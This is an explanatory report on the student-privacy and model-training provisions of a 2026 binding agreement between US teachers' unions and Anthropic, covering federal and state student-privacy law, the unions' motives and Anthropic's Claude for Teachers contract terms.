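# Student data privacy and model-training terms in the AFT–Anthropic schools agreement

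## The parties, the data and the student privacy law behind the agreement

On 10 November 2026 two US teachers' unions announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, on safety, privacy and transparency in schools. According to AFT (2026), the agreement makes standards in those areas enforceable in thousands of K-12 schools (kindergarten to twelfth grade, roughly ages 5 to 18). Anthropic signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which forbids the company to use school data, including what teachers and students enter into its educational products, to train, fine-tune, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. The one exception is limited work on detecting harm and security threats. The ban still applies if names and other identifiers are removed from the data.

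### The parties

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the larger of the two unions, has 1.875 million members by its own count. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) lists teachers, school staff, university faculty, public employees and nurses among them. The United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City affiliate, has about 200,000 members.

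Anthropic's formal counterpart, though, is the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), a teacher-training body in New York. The two unions founded it in July 2025 in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which also fund it. The Academy offers AFT members free courses on AI, according to Education International's *United States* (2025), and its target is more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive. The Academy set out its conditions for AI companies in a memorandum of agreement with ten principles (the Standard). Microsoft signed a version on 7 September 2026 (the September text), and Anthropic later signed its own (the Anthropic text).

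Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and the general public. Its main product for schools is Claude for Teachers, a free version for verified US K-12 educators. Students are not allowed to use it.

### What a teacher's use of Claude creates

Suppose a sixth-grade teacher uploads a class list with reading scores and attendance, and asks Claude to sort the class into three groups and adapt a text for each. The case is an ordinary one. When Anthropic launched the product in July 2026, its own examples of use included uploading rosters, diagnostic results, attendance records and teacher notes, as three school lawyers, Maher, Smith and Zittoun (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Free "Claude for Teachers" AI Tool*, pointed out to Connecticut districts. That one request can produce several kinds of data:

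- The prompt, meaning whatever the teacher types. It may name a child and describe a difficulty at home.
- The uploaded files. The data processing agreement (DPA) attached to Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* (the K-12 Terms) lists what a school might send, including grades, test results, discipline records and special education data.
- The output. A list of the children in the weakest reading group is a new record about those children, even if nobody at the school had ever written one.
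- Memory files: facts, preferences or conversation summaries that the product saves so that it can draw on them in a later session.
- Metadata, such as the account, the device and the time of the request.

Under the Anthropic text, all of these are Student Data if they relate directly to an identifiable student. A wider term, Covered Data, adds anything that belongs to or comes from educators, administrators or the EDU Customer, which is the Standard's name for a US educational body that licenses a company's educational AI product. A lesson plan that mentions no child is therefore Covered Data. Covered Data excludes Telemetry Data, which is technical information about how the product runs that nobody could reasonably link to a student or educator. A company may use Telemetry Data for purposes such as debugging and product improvement, but not to train generative models.

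### Answering, storing and training

Claude has to process the class list to answer the teacher. Anthropic's servers break the text into short units called tokens and run them through the model, which computes a reply one token at a time. The reply depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training. Answering a request does not change the weights, so the model itself retains no information from the class list after replying.

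Storage means that the company also keeps a copy of the exchange, usually in a database under the user's account, so that the teacher can reopen it or staff can investigate misuse. A service can process text without storing it. The Standard calls this zero data retention, meaning that the service keeps no prompts or responses after the session ends. Memory files are also a form of storage, although users may mistake them for learning. The product usually saves a note and inserts it into later prompts without changing the model's weights, so deleting the note removes the memory.

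Training changes a model's weights. A developer runs text through the model, measures the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make the text slightly more probable. Repeating this over many documents teaches the model patterns they share, but can also leave it with details that occur in only one of them. The Anthropic text defines training broadly, as any use of data to develop or alter a model's weights, parameters or behaviors. That includes fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of documents.

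*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models memorize private details from real student essays, in which annotators had marked names, email addresses, phone numbers, ID numbers and postal addresses. The researchers split the essays in half and fine-tuned one model on each half. Each model gave the private details in its own half a higher probability than a model that had never seen them. A model can learn to predict an essay's grammar from other essays, but it can predict a student's phone number only by storing it. The usual precaution, stopping training once performance on unseen text no longer improves, removed much of the memorization but not all of it. A penalty designed for the purpose reduced it nearly to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of performance. The study used small collections of text, which favor memorization because models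 retain more of each example when there are fewer of them. It also used small models, though model size had no consistent effect when training was stopped early. The results therefore do not give a memorization rate for a model like Claude, but they show that ordinary schoolwork contains the kind of detail a model is liable to store.

Removing such a detail from a model is much harder than deleting a file, because no single weight holds the phone number. Researchers have instead developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model until it stops producing the unwanted information. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these methods. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters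 until the models could recite every entry. They then applied the unlearning methods to some of the entries. After one method, a model asked for the postcodes produced only nonsense, so the method seemed to have worked completely. But when the researchers had the model pick the letter or digit it now rated *least* likely at each position, they recovered about 97% of the postcodes. This worked because the method had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the model's ranking.

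The attack needs some favorable conditions. Hu and colleagues had full access to the model's internal probabilities, which a teacher or an outside hacker using Claude would not have, and they knew the format of a postcode. The 97% figure comes from the postcodes of only about five invented people, and one of the five methods resisted the attack considerably better than the rest. The attack recovered nothing from a model they trained from scratch without the entries, but they consider such retraining computationally infeasible for a large commercial model. A school that learns a company has already trained on its records can have the stored copies deleted but has no practical way to make sure the model no longer retains them, so a rule about training protects records mainly when it is applied beforehand.

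### Controller and processor

Privacy laws and contracts often divide responsibility between two roles. The controller decides why and how to use personal data. The processor handles the data for the controller and on its instructions. The terms come from European data protection law, and many US states have adopted them or close equivalents.

Under the DPA, the customer is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. Anthropic may process personal data only to provide or maintain the service and in line with the customer's documented instructions, unless a law requires otherwise. A company that trains a general model on a school's records is pursuing its own purpose, as a controller does, so a vendor that remains strictly a processor has little room to train on those records even where no clause mentions training.

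The roles are less clear when a teacher signs up alone. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* help page says individual users are the controller of whatever they submit. But a teacher usually lacks the authority to decide what happens to a school's records, and the same page tells teachers to leave out identifiable student information unless they have authorization from their school or district. The school's authority over its records comes from federal law.

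### Federal law: FERPA and COPPA

Several statutes already limit what a software vendor may do with student records, and they apply to AI products as they do to online gradebooks. AFT therefore overstated the gap in student privacy law when it said, as Microsoft signed in September, that there were no meaningful federal or state rules on AI in schools. The union has a better case on model training, because the main statutes were all written before chatbots reached classrooms.

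The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education funds. These schools need written consent from a parent, or from the student once the student turns 18, before they disclose identifiable information from education records, unless an exception applies. Schools seldom collect consent for each piece of software and instead rely on the exception for "school officials", which Department of Education regulations extend to outside contractors. The contractor must perform a service that the school would otherwise use its own employees for, and the school must keep direct control over how the contractor uses and maintains the records. The contractor may use the records only for the purpose the school shared them for, and may not pass them on without authorization.

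The K-12 Terms follow this route. The customer designates Anthropic as a school official, acknowledges that student data remains under the school's control, and guarantees that it has the legal authority to make the designation. A district can give that guarantee, but a teacher with an individual account often cannot, and in July only individual accounts were on offer. Maher and colleagues therefore advised districts to tell staff what they could and could not upload. They also raised the unsettled question of whether the conversations themselves become records that parents may ask to see under FERPA or that the public may request under Connecticut's freedom of information law.

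FERPA's regulations do not mention model training. A vendor that received a class list for lesson planning and then trained a general model on it would struggle to describe that as the purpose of the disclosure, so the limit on purpose probably rules out such training. But the limit covers only identifiable information. Once a school or its contractor has removed the identifiers and reasonably concluded that nobody could work out who the students are, FERPA allows release without consent and does not prevent a company from training on the result. The Department can enforce the act by withholding a school's federal funds. If a vendor improperly passes on records, the Department can also bar it from that school's records for at least five years. Parents cannot sue under the act, as the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002).

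The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 applies to companies directly. A company that runs a commercial online service aimed at children under 13, or that knows it is collecting information from a child under 13, must notify parents, obtain their verifiable consent, and keep the information only as long as it needs to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act. COPPA covers information collected from children, not information an adult enters about them. Claude for Teachers has no student accounts, so the sixth-grade class list raises a question under FERPA rather than COPPA.

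COPPA matters more for the Standard as a whole, which also covers products that students use themselves. In the September text of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), as Microsoft signed it, responsibility for obtaining consent depends on the company's role. Where the company is a controller, it must obtain parental consent for children under 13 if the law requires it. Where the company is a processor, the EDU Customer must either obtain the consent or choose which products to switch off.

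The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave most operators until 22 April 2026 to comply. An operator now needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. It must also have a written retention policy, and it may not keep children's information indefinitely. The definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. In its explanation of the rule, the Commission said that disclosing a child's information to train or develop AI is not integral to a service and therefore needs the separate consent. This requirement limits training only when one company discloses the data to another. An operator that trains its own model on data it collected itself is subject to the rule's general requirements on notice, consent and retention.

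Schools often give consent in place of parents. The FTC proposed adding this practice to the COPPA rule but then left it out, so schools still rely on older guidance. Under that guidance, a school's consent is valid only if the company uses the data for the school's educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. Training a commercial model would be hard to fit within that limit. The FTC can also seek remedies after data has been misused. In a 2022 COPPA settlement with the FTC, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms it had built from data that its Kurbo app had improperly collected from children. Destroying a model avoids the problem of making it unlearn the data.

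### State law: New York and Connecticut

New York's Education Law 2-d, enacted in 2014, covers the schools where the UFT's members work. A vendor that receives student data from a New York district must have a written contract that states the only purposes for which the vendor will use the data and what will happen to it when the contract ends. The vendor must also encrypt the data, maintain a security and privacy plan, and report a breach to the district within seven days of discovering it. The vendor may not sell identifiable student information or use it for commercial purposes.

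Neither the law nor the state's 2020 regulations mention model training, but the regulations come close by defining a commercial purpose to include using student data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". If "to students" applies only to "market", the definition covers most training on identifiable records. If it applies to all three verbs, a company could argue that improving a product for teachers is not a commercial purpose. The contract's own list of purposes would usually prevent that use anyway. The law protects teachers much less than students: it covers data from their performance evaluations but not their prompts or lesson plans. FERPA and COPPA don't protect teachers' own work either, but the Standard's Covered Data includes it.

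Connecticut's 2016 student data privacy statute also requires a written contract between the vendor and the local or regional board of education. The contract must provide that the vendor does not own the student data, that the board can have the data deleted, and that the vendor will use it only as the contract authorizes. A separate part of the statute covers operators of online services designed and marketed for schools, with or without a contract. It bars them from selling student information, using it for targeted advertising or building profiles of students for non-school purposes.

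Connecticut's statute is the more permissive of the two on training. It lets an operator use student information to maintain and improve its own service, and use de-identified or aggregated information to develop and improve its other products. A company could plausibly read that as permission to train on de-identified schoolwork. The Anthropic text removes that permission for the data it covers, because its training ban includes de-identified and aggregated data. Where the Standard is stricter than a statute, the stricter protection applies, as far as the law permits.

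## Why the unions wanted written limits on data use

The AFT was asking AI companies for data privacy agreements in August 2025, fifteen months before Anthropic announced one. By then it was also taking money from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had agreed that July to pay for the Academy.

### The Academy and its funders

The AFT and the UFT announced the Academy on 8 July 2025. *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged a combined $23 million over five years. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) put Microsoft's share at $12.5 million. OpenAI promised $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic offered $500,000, about 2% of the total.

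The money was for a training center in Manhattan that would offer workshops on site and online. The target was to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, about a tenth of the US teaching workforce, and AFT estimated that they would reach more than 7.2 million students. That audience is valuable to a company that wants its product in classrooms.

Roy Bahat, an AFT member who runs Bloomberg's venture capital arm, first proposed the academy. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, told Gecker that the union then initiated contact with the companies. She had met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in 2023, and later contacted OpenAI because she wanted training that did not tie teachers to one company's tools. Under the terms Gecker described, educators design and lead the courses, and the union owns the materials.

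### The case for a seat at the table

The AFT expected its members to object to its work with AI companies and published answers in advance. Its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) said the union was working with the companies out of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". It argued that AI was already changing schools and that a union that stayed away would have no say in how. It admitted that many technology companies had not earned the public's trust. It also called data privacy "non-negotiable" but named no privacy terms that the companies had accepted.

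Federal politics made the argument more urgent. In AFT's launch-day email to members, Weingarten pointed to an attempt in Congress to block AI regulation for ten years. "No one is going to help us but us," she wrote. Two weeks later, the union's executive council endorsed the Academy in a resolution, *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*. The council also committed the union to seeking its existing AI guardrails, including student privacy, in labor contracts and state and local legislation.

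At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Weingarten predicted that some states would regulate AI in schools but the federal government would not, according to Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025). Without federal law, she said, the AFT had gone directly to a few chosen companies to work out baseline rules such as data privacy agreements. She feared that a teacher might "trip inadvertently" by entering data that later turned up in "Elon Musk's DOGE machine", a reference to the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The union was therefore seeking privacy terms from companies before the 2026 backlash against classroom AI, although Weingarten had not yet called for a binding contract.

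### The objection to the money

Many critics thought the union had compromised itself. Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) quoted Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, calling the Academy less an academy than "a storefront". Matt Miller, a Spanish teacher and author, told the same outlet that money means influence, and asked whether the courses would become tutorials for the sponsors' products. Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten’s AI Betrayal* called the partnership a corporate public relations stunt and a betrayal of organized labor's principles.

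*American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, a history compiled from public sources by a critic of the partnerships, makes a more detailed case. It complains that neither the contracts nor a full account of the money was public, and argues that the AFT did not need the funding. The union had collected $220 million in dues in the year to mid-2024 and held $60 million in investments. The companies' $23 million comes to $4.6 million a year, or about 2% of those dues. Weingarten argued that schools lacked the industry's money and that nobody else had offered to help. The figures suggest that the AFT could have paid for at least a smaller program itself, and that the union, though perhaps not the Academy, could survive losing the sponsors and so depends on them less than the critics feared.

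Rob Weil, the AFT's director of research, policy and field programs, replied that developers "don't get to engage with us" unless they accept training that favors no company's tools. The little evidence available supports him, though it comes from a single workshop. Gecker reported that teachers at a union workshop in San Antonio in September 2025 made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and two tools built for schools. Google was not a sponsor of the Academy. Anthropic was, but Gecker did not list Claude among the tools used.

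Sparks (2026) reported in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* that, after ten months of partnership, Weingarten said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. She said they had been slower to accept the Academy's standards on safety, privacy and data security, because they would have to change their products. Since Weingarten has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, her complaint is more credible than her praise. Her complaint also suggests that the union still made demands its sponsors disliked, despite taking their money.

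### The April 2026 call for a moratorium

While those negotiations continued, other groups were demanding that schools stop using the products. On 16 April 2026 Fairplay, a US nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, called for a five-year pause, from preschool to twelfth grade, on generative AI that students use themselves, such as chatbots and AI tutors. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organizations and 142 experts from the US and Canada signed.

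In Fairplay's position statement, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), the signatories listed the privacy and autonomy of students and educators first among the things generative AI products threatened. They warned that companies could use students' interactions to build intimate profiles of them, keep them on their devices longer and train models. Doing so without consent, they said, might break state and federal law. As an example, they said that Amira, a reading tutor, was collecting recordings of students' voices to train its models.

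They also criticized Anthropic by name, pointing out that the company barred people under 18 from its own product while its models powered MagicSchool AI, a platform common in schools. A company can refuse children as direct users and still sell its model to a business that accepts them, so an age limit on Claude reveals little about whether student data reaches Anthropic's models through other companies' products.

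Privacy was only part of the signatories' case. They argued at greater length that chatbots weaken children's thinking, relationships and mental health. A contract about data would do little to address those concerns. The signatories also wanted a product to improve learning and demonstrate "absolute safety", including on data, before it returned to schools, so a privacy agreement alone would not be enough.

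In New York City, parents and teachers rallied at City Hall for a two-year moratorium. Nearly 2,000 people had signed their petition, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, teachers, students and advocates rally at City Hall*.

### Weingarten's speech of 27 May 2026

Six weeks after Fairplay's call, Weingarten set out a ten-point plan at the National Press Club in Washington. She said she was not calling for an AI ban or "a Chromebook bonfire", but her demands went well beyond the union's position of the previous summer. In the text of the speech, Weingarten (2026), in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, asked for:

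- no student-facing AI in elementary schools, and supervision by educators wherever older students use it;
- no screens from preschool to second grade, even for tests, unless there is a compelling reason such as a child's special needs;
- a ban on "social companion" chatbots, which simulate human relationships, until at least age 16;
- a "gold standard" for safety and privacy, with companies that cannot meet it shut out of K-12 schools.

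The gold standard was the draft that became the Standard. Weingarten said the union was negotiating it through the Academy "in the absence of federal legislation", and that she wanted a binding agreement between schools and any company offering them AI services. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in principle to its main tenets, but she warned that "it's not done until it's done". The plan also included a tax on large technology companies and a research consortium that, unlike the union's own teacher training, would take no money from the industry it studied.

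Weingarten attributed the change of position mainly to what she had learned about screens. In a column that AFT published in June, she described a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of *The Anxious Generation*, about how technology was making children sedentary, solitary and anxious. "That was my OMG moment," she wrote. In the speech she also cited a survey of 3,000 teachers, 88% of whom said their students' attention spans were getting shorter. She cited the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath as well, who had found that reading and math scores were rising before states expanded classroom technology and often fell afterwards. Weingarten acknowledged that correlation does not prove causation. Horvath had also signed Fairplay's statement in April, so the union and the moratorium campaign were drawing on some of the same research. It would be an inference to say that the campaign pushed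 Weingarten to harden her position.

This research explains why the union wanted children to spend less time with AI, but none of it concerned data. The union had first demanded privacy terms almost a year earlier, for separate reasons. In 2026 it began demanding them as a binding contract, with a penalty for companies that refused it.

Delegates to the AFT's convention made the plan union policy in July. Their resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, called for barring any provider "unable or unwilling" to meet the gold standards from schools and from access to student and educator data. The union was still negotiating with the companies then, according to Sparks (2026) in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*.

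The delay left the union open to criticism when Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers the same month and Weingarten said in the announcement that the union and the company were working on the gold standard together. Benjamin Riley, an education writer who had also criticized the Academy's funding, noted in Cognitive Resonance's *Why is Claude for Teachers?* that Anthropic was encouraging teachers to upload student rosters but leaving them to remove the identifying details. He asked whether this was what Weingarten meant by a gold standard.

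### New York City and Los Angeles restrict student AI

On 2 September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium for children from the city's preschool program for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the city's enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city made exceptions for some students, including those with disabilities who need assistive technology, and prohibited companion chatbots in every grade. Up to 50,000 high school students may take part in five supervised pilots, which the city said it had chosen partly for their data privacy standards.

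Mamdani gave data privacy as one reason for New York's restrictions on student AI use, saying that families "deserve to know that their children's data won't be mined by big tech" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). The city also planned to switch off the generative AI features of roughly 38 other products and to drop any product whose AI it could not disable. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called the policy a "knee-jerk reaction" that would hurt poor children most, since wealthier families would give their own children access to AI anyway. Kelly Clancy, a parent who leads a group campaigning for caution about AI in schools, thought the policy too weak and said the pilots would make high school students "guinea pigs for big tech".

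The Los Angeles moratorium on student AI use covers students of all ages, but only on district-owned devices. The district had no policy yet for students' own devices. Senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority to comply with the school board's June vote to limit screen time. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that board members learned of it at a committee meeting, and that one was uneasy because the board had never authorized it.

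The AFT said that both districts had adopted a framework similar to Weingarten's. The frameworks are similar, but that does not show that she caused either decision. She said in May that Los Angeles had begun to retreat from classroom screens a month before the speech. Weingarten supported both moratoriums, and she told reporters that the major reason for New York's was to stop "cognitive offloading", meaning that students let AI do their thinking for them, according to K-12 Dive. UFT president Michael Mulgrew also backed the city's ban. Sparks (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that he wanted teachers with AI training to examine the products before the city considered lifting the ban.

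Neither moratorium applies to teachers. New York's guidance from March still lets them use AI, with caution, to plan lessons, write to parents and analyze student data. A teacher there could upload a class list with reading scores if the tool met the district's safety standards. Because student records can reach AI companies even when students don't use chatbots, a district with a strict moratorium still needs rules on what a vendor may do with the data.

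### Why the unions sought a contract

The unions' most consistent reason was that governments had not acted. Weingarten said so in August 2025 and again in her speech. In a June column, *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning*, Weingarten (2026) compared hoping for help from the Trump administration to "waiting for Godot". The convention delegates, in more careful wording than the AFT's in September, complained that there was no "comprehensive" federal and state regulation of AI and student data privacy in schools. Seven state legislatures passed laws on school devices and digital tools in 2026, Klein reported, but the examples she gave limited screen time and the use of AI to grade students, not model training.

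The unions did not present a contract as a replacement for legislation. When Microsoft signed in September, Weingarten called the agreement "a very important first step" and said she wanted "safeguards in law" (Gioino, 2026, *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*).

Weingarten also argued that the existing privacy laws were too old. She said FERPA and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, "never envisioned the advent of AI". The argument is strongest for de-identified data and teachers' own work, which FERPA leaves largely unprotected.

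Both union presidents also wanted leverage over vendors. Weingarten dismissed anything short of legally enforceable terms as "simply a wish list". Mulgrew said in a statement AFT released that the agreement would let districts end contracts with companies that broke the rules and seek damages from them. The US has about 13,000 school districts, and few can negotiate with a company of Microsoft's size on equal terms. With a standard text, each district doesn't have to win the same clauses alone.

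The union also gained leverage by calling for companies that refused to sign to be shut out of schools, but it could not enforce this itself, because districts and states decide what schools buy. New York City's moratorium showed that a large district was willing to switch products off, and the AFT said that its agreement with Microsoft built on the city's ban. The moratorium may have hurried the last stage of those talks, but it did not start them. The unions and Microsoft announced their agreement a week after the moratorium, following months of negotiation, and Microsoft had agreed in principle by May.

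Mulgrew also gave a more practical reason. Gioino quoted him describing a parent with two jobs who sees a teacher using AI and asks what is happening to the child's data. Sparks pointed out that teachers often cannot know whether the material they upload will train a model. Without an enforceable promise from the vendor, they cannot reassure the parent.

Teachers also had their own work to protect. The July resolution objected that AI companies often use the work of educators and other professionals without consent or payment. Weingarten had suggested in August 2025 that future strikes might concern intellectual property and employee data privacy, according to Education Week (2025). These concerns probably explain why the Standard protects lesson plans and teachers' prompts along with student records. They may also help explain why the unions approached the vendors, since a labor contract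 binds the district that employs the teachers but not a software company.

The funding dispute may have been another motive, though neither president gave it as a reason. Critics had said since 2025 that the companies were buying the union's approval, and Weingarten could answer them by pointing to a contract that restricted those companies.

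## What Anthropic had already promised teachers by August 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers on 14 July 2026, four months before it signed the Standard, it promised not to train its models on teachers' conversations and published contract terms written for schools. The agreement with the unions later widened the training ban. The July terms were also weaker because Anthropic offered them only to individual teachers, who usually had no authority to hand over student records.

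### What teachers get, and until when

Claude for Teachers is open to classroom teachers and other certificated staff in US K-12 schools, including librarians, counselors and instructional coaches. They get the features of Claude Pro, Anthropic's paid plan for individuals, and a set of teaching "skills" for tasks such as planning lessons and adapting them for students at different levels. Claude can also look up every state's academic standards through Learning Commons, the education arm of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.

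The package includes Claude Code and Cowork, which let Claude work through a folder of files or repeat a task on a schedule. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude reviews each day's exit tickets (short checks at the end of a lesson) at 4 p.m. and adapts the next day's plan. A tool that does this every school day can take in far more classwork than a teacher would paste into a chat. Teachers can also connect Claude to other companies' products, such as MagicSchool and Snorkl. Under the K-12 Terms, Anthropic is not responsible for those products, so a teacher who sends student data to one has to rely on that company's promises.

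At launch, Anthropic offered a full year of free access to anyone who signed up by 30 June 2027. *Getting started with Claude for Teachers* described the period as "at least a year". The offer was the same at the end of August, when districts could join. *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026) reports that Drew Bent, the company's education lead, hoped to keep the product free for longer and said his team had no revenue goals. By November, Anthropic had replaced the rolling year with a single end date, 30 July 2028, which gave teachers who joined on launch day about an extra year and will give those who join on 30 June 2027 an extra month.

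### Individual accounts and district organizations

At first, teachers could only join individually, by verifying their job with a school email address and accepting the K-12 Terms themselves. On 28 August 2026, Anthropic opened a second route, announced in *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026). An administrator sets up a free organization for the whole school or district, accepts the K-12 Terms and the DPA once for everyone, and connects the district's email domain. Teachers then sign in with their usual district login. Teachers with individual accounts under a district address move into the organization, and nobody can open a new personal Claude account with a district address.

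The district's administrators choose which features, models and outside connections teachers may use. The organization's primary owner can also switch on a tool for reading or deleting any member's chats, files and projects. A district responsible for student records can use it to find and remove a class list that someone should not have uploaded, but it also lets the district, as the teachers' employer, read their prompts. The DPA restricts what Anthropic does with those prompts but places no such limits on the district, so teachers worried about their own privacy at work would have to raise it in bargaining.

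### The K-12 Terms

A single sentence in the K-12 Terms bars Anthropic from training models on Customer Content, meaning the customer's inputs and Claude's outputs. The ban has no exceptions, whereas the Standard allows some safety work. But the K-12 Terms do not define training, and the ban does not mention metadata.

A separate clause lets Anthropic use any feedback a customer gives. It does not make clear whether a teacher who rates a reply is also submitting the conversation as feedback. The conversation would remain Customer Content, so the training ban should still apply.

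The customer keeps all rights to inputs and owns the outputs. This partly answers the unions' complaint that AI companies take teachers' work without payment, since Anthropic gives up any claim to a lesson plan that Claude helped write. It doesn't settle whether the teacher or the district owns the plan, although the K-12 Terms assign the outputs to the district when the district is the customer.

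For a teacher with an individual account, the liability clauses are the least favorable part of the contract. The contract limits each side's liability for damages to $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, which means $100 for a free product. The limit does not apply to the customer's duty to defend Anthropic against third-party claims over data the customer supplied. If parents sued Anthropic over a class list that a teacher had uploaded without permission, the company could ask the teacher to cover the cost, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law. Anthropic's matching duty to defend the customer covers only intellectual property claims over paid use, so it does not protect a teacher on a free account.

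Clauses like these are common in contracts between businesses, which have lawyers and insurance, but public bodies often cannot accept them. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) adjusts several of them for public schools, charter schools, districts and state education agencies. It took effect on 28 August, the day the district route opened. It does not apply to private schools or to individual accounts, including those of public school teachers.

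| | Individual teacher | Public school or district |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law | California | The customer's own state |
| Disputes | Arbitration in San Francisco, with no class actions | The same, unless state law prohibits arbitration |
| Outsiders' claims against Anthropic over the customer's data | The customer must cover them | The customer must cover them, unless state law prohibits it |
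| Changes to the terms | Anthropic can make them on 30 days' notice | Anthropic needs the customer's agreement to make material changes before renewal |

The rule on changes matters most for model training. Anthropic could drop the training ban for individual teachers with a month's notice, though not retroactively. A public district would keep the ban until its current term ended, but if it renewed, it would accept any terms Anthropic had introduced in the meantime.

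Even if the ban is removed, the DPA still limits the use of personal data to running the service. Its amendment clause lets Anthropic revise it where privacy law changes. But a lesson plan that names nobody contains no personal data, so teachers depend almost entirely on the one sentence in the K-12 Terms to protect that kind of work.

### The data processing agreement

Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) took effect on launch day. It makes the customer the data controller and forbids Anthropic from selling or "sharing" personal data or student data. In California's privacy law, "sharing" means passing data on for a certain kind of targeted advertising.

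Anthropic must notify the customer within 48 hours of learning that a failure of its security has exposed personal data. Sparks reported that Microsoft has 72 hours under the September text, so Anthropic's own terms were already stricter on this point than what the unions first obtained. The duty covers only failures of Anthropic's security, so a teacher's unauthorized upload of records is not a breach under the DPA, even if the district considers it one.

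Once the contract ends, Anthropic has 30 days to delete all customer data, including copies held by its subcontractors. It may keep data the law requires it to store, data it needs to resolve a dispute with the customer, and data "necessary to combat harmful use of the Services". On its help page, Anthropic tells districts only about the legal exception. The exception for harmful use is the most open-ended, because the DPA neither defines harmful use nor limits how long Anthropic may keep data on that ground. The DPA sets no deletion date while the contract continues, so a teacher who wants old chats gone has to delete them.

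The DPA's definition of Student Data excludes de-identified data. If the sixth-grade teacher removes the names and every other identifying detail from the class list before uploading it, the list is no longer Student Data and the ban on selling student data no longer covers it. Anthropic still must not try to identify the children, and the training ban still covers the list because it is still an input.

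The case is harder when Anthropic itself strips the identifiers from a conversation, because the K-12 Terms leave open whether the stripped copy still counts as Customer Content. A company that wanted to train on the copy could argue that it does not, but Anthropic has publicly promised never to train on these conversations. The Standard removes the doubt because its ban includes de-identified data.

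By late November Anthropic had strengthened the DPA. The later version bars the company from using school data for marketing or targeted advertising, and from building a profile of a student unless the customer directs it to. It also requires Anthropic to delete data within a reasonable time when the customer asks. The July version had none of this wording, though its general limits on the purposes data could be used for would have ruled out much of the same conduct.

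### Teachers on ordinary Claude accounts

None of these promises covers a teacher who uses an ordinary Claude account. The Free, Pro and Max plans come under Anthropic's consumer terms, and Anthropic changed the training rules in those terms in August 2025. Until then, it had trained on consumer chats only if users opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a memo for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow Anthropic to train on chats unless the user opts out.

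Anthropic gave users a choice about the change. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told existing users that they would see a pop-up and had to choose a setting by 8 October to keep using Claude. New users would choose at signup. But the law firm Goldfarb Gross Seligman warned clients in its *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the default was to allow training. A teacher who clicked through the pop-up in a hurry may have agreed without noticing.

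The setting also determines how long Anthropic keeps the data: five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who don't. The company said it would not use deleted conversations in future training and that it used automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) confirms that consumers still controlled the training setting in July 2026.

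Anthropic will still train on conversations from users who have opted out if its systems flag them for safety review or the user gives feedback on them. For example, if a teacher who has opted out clicks thumbs-down on a badly sorted reading group, Anthropic receives the related conversation, perhaps including the children's names, and may keep it for five years.

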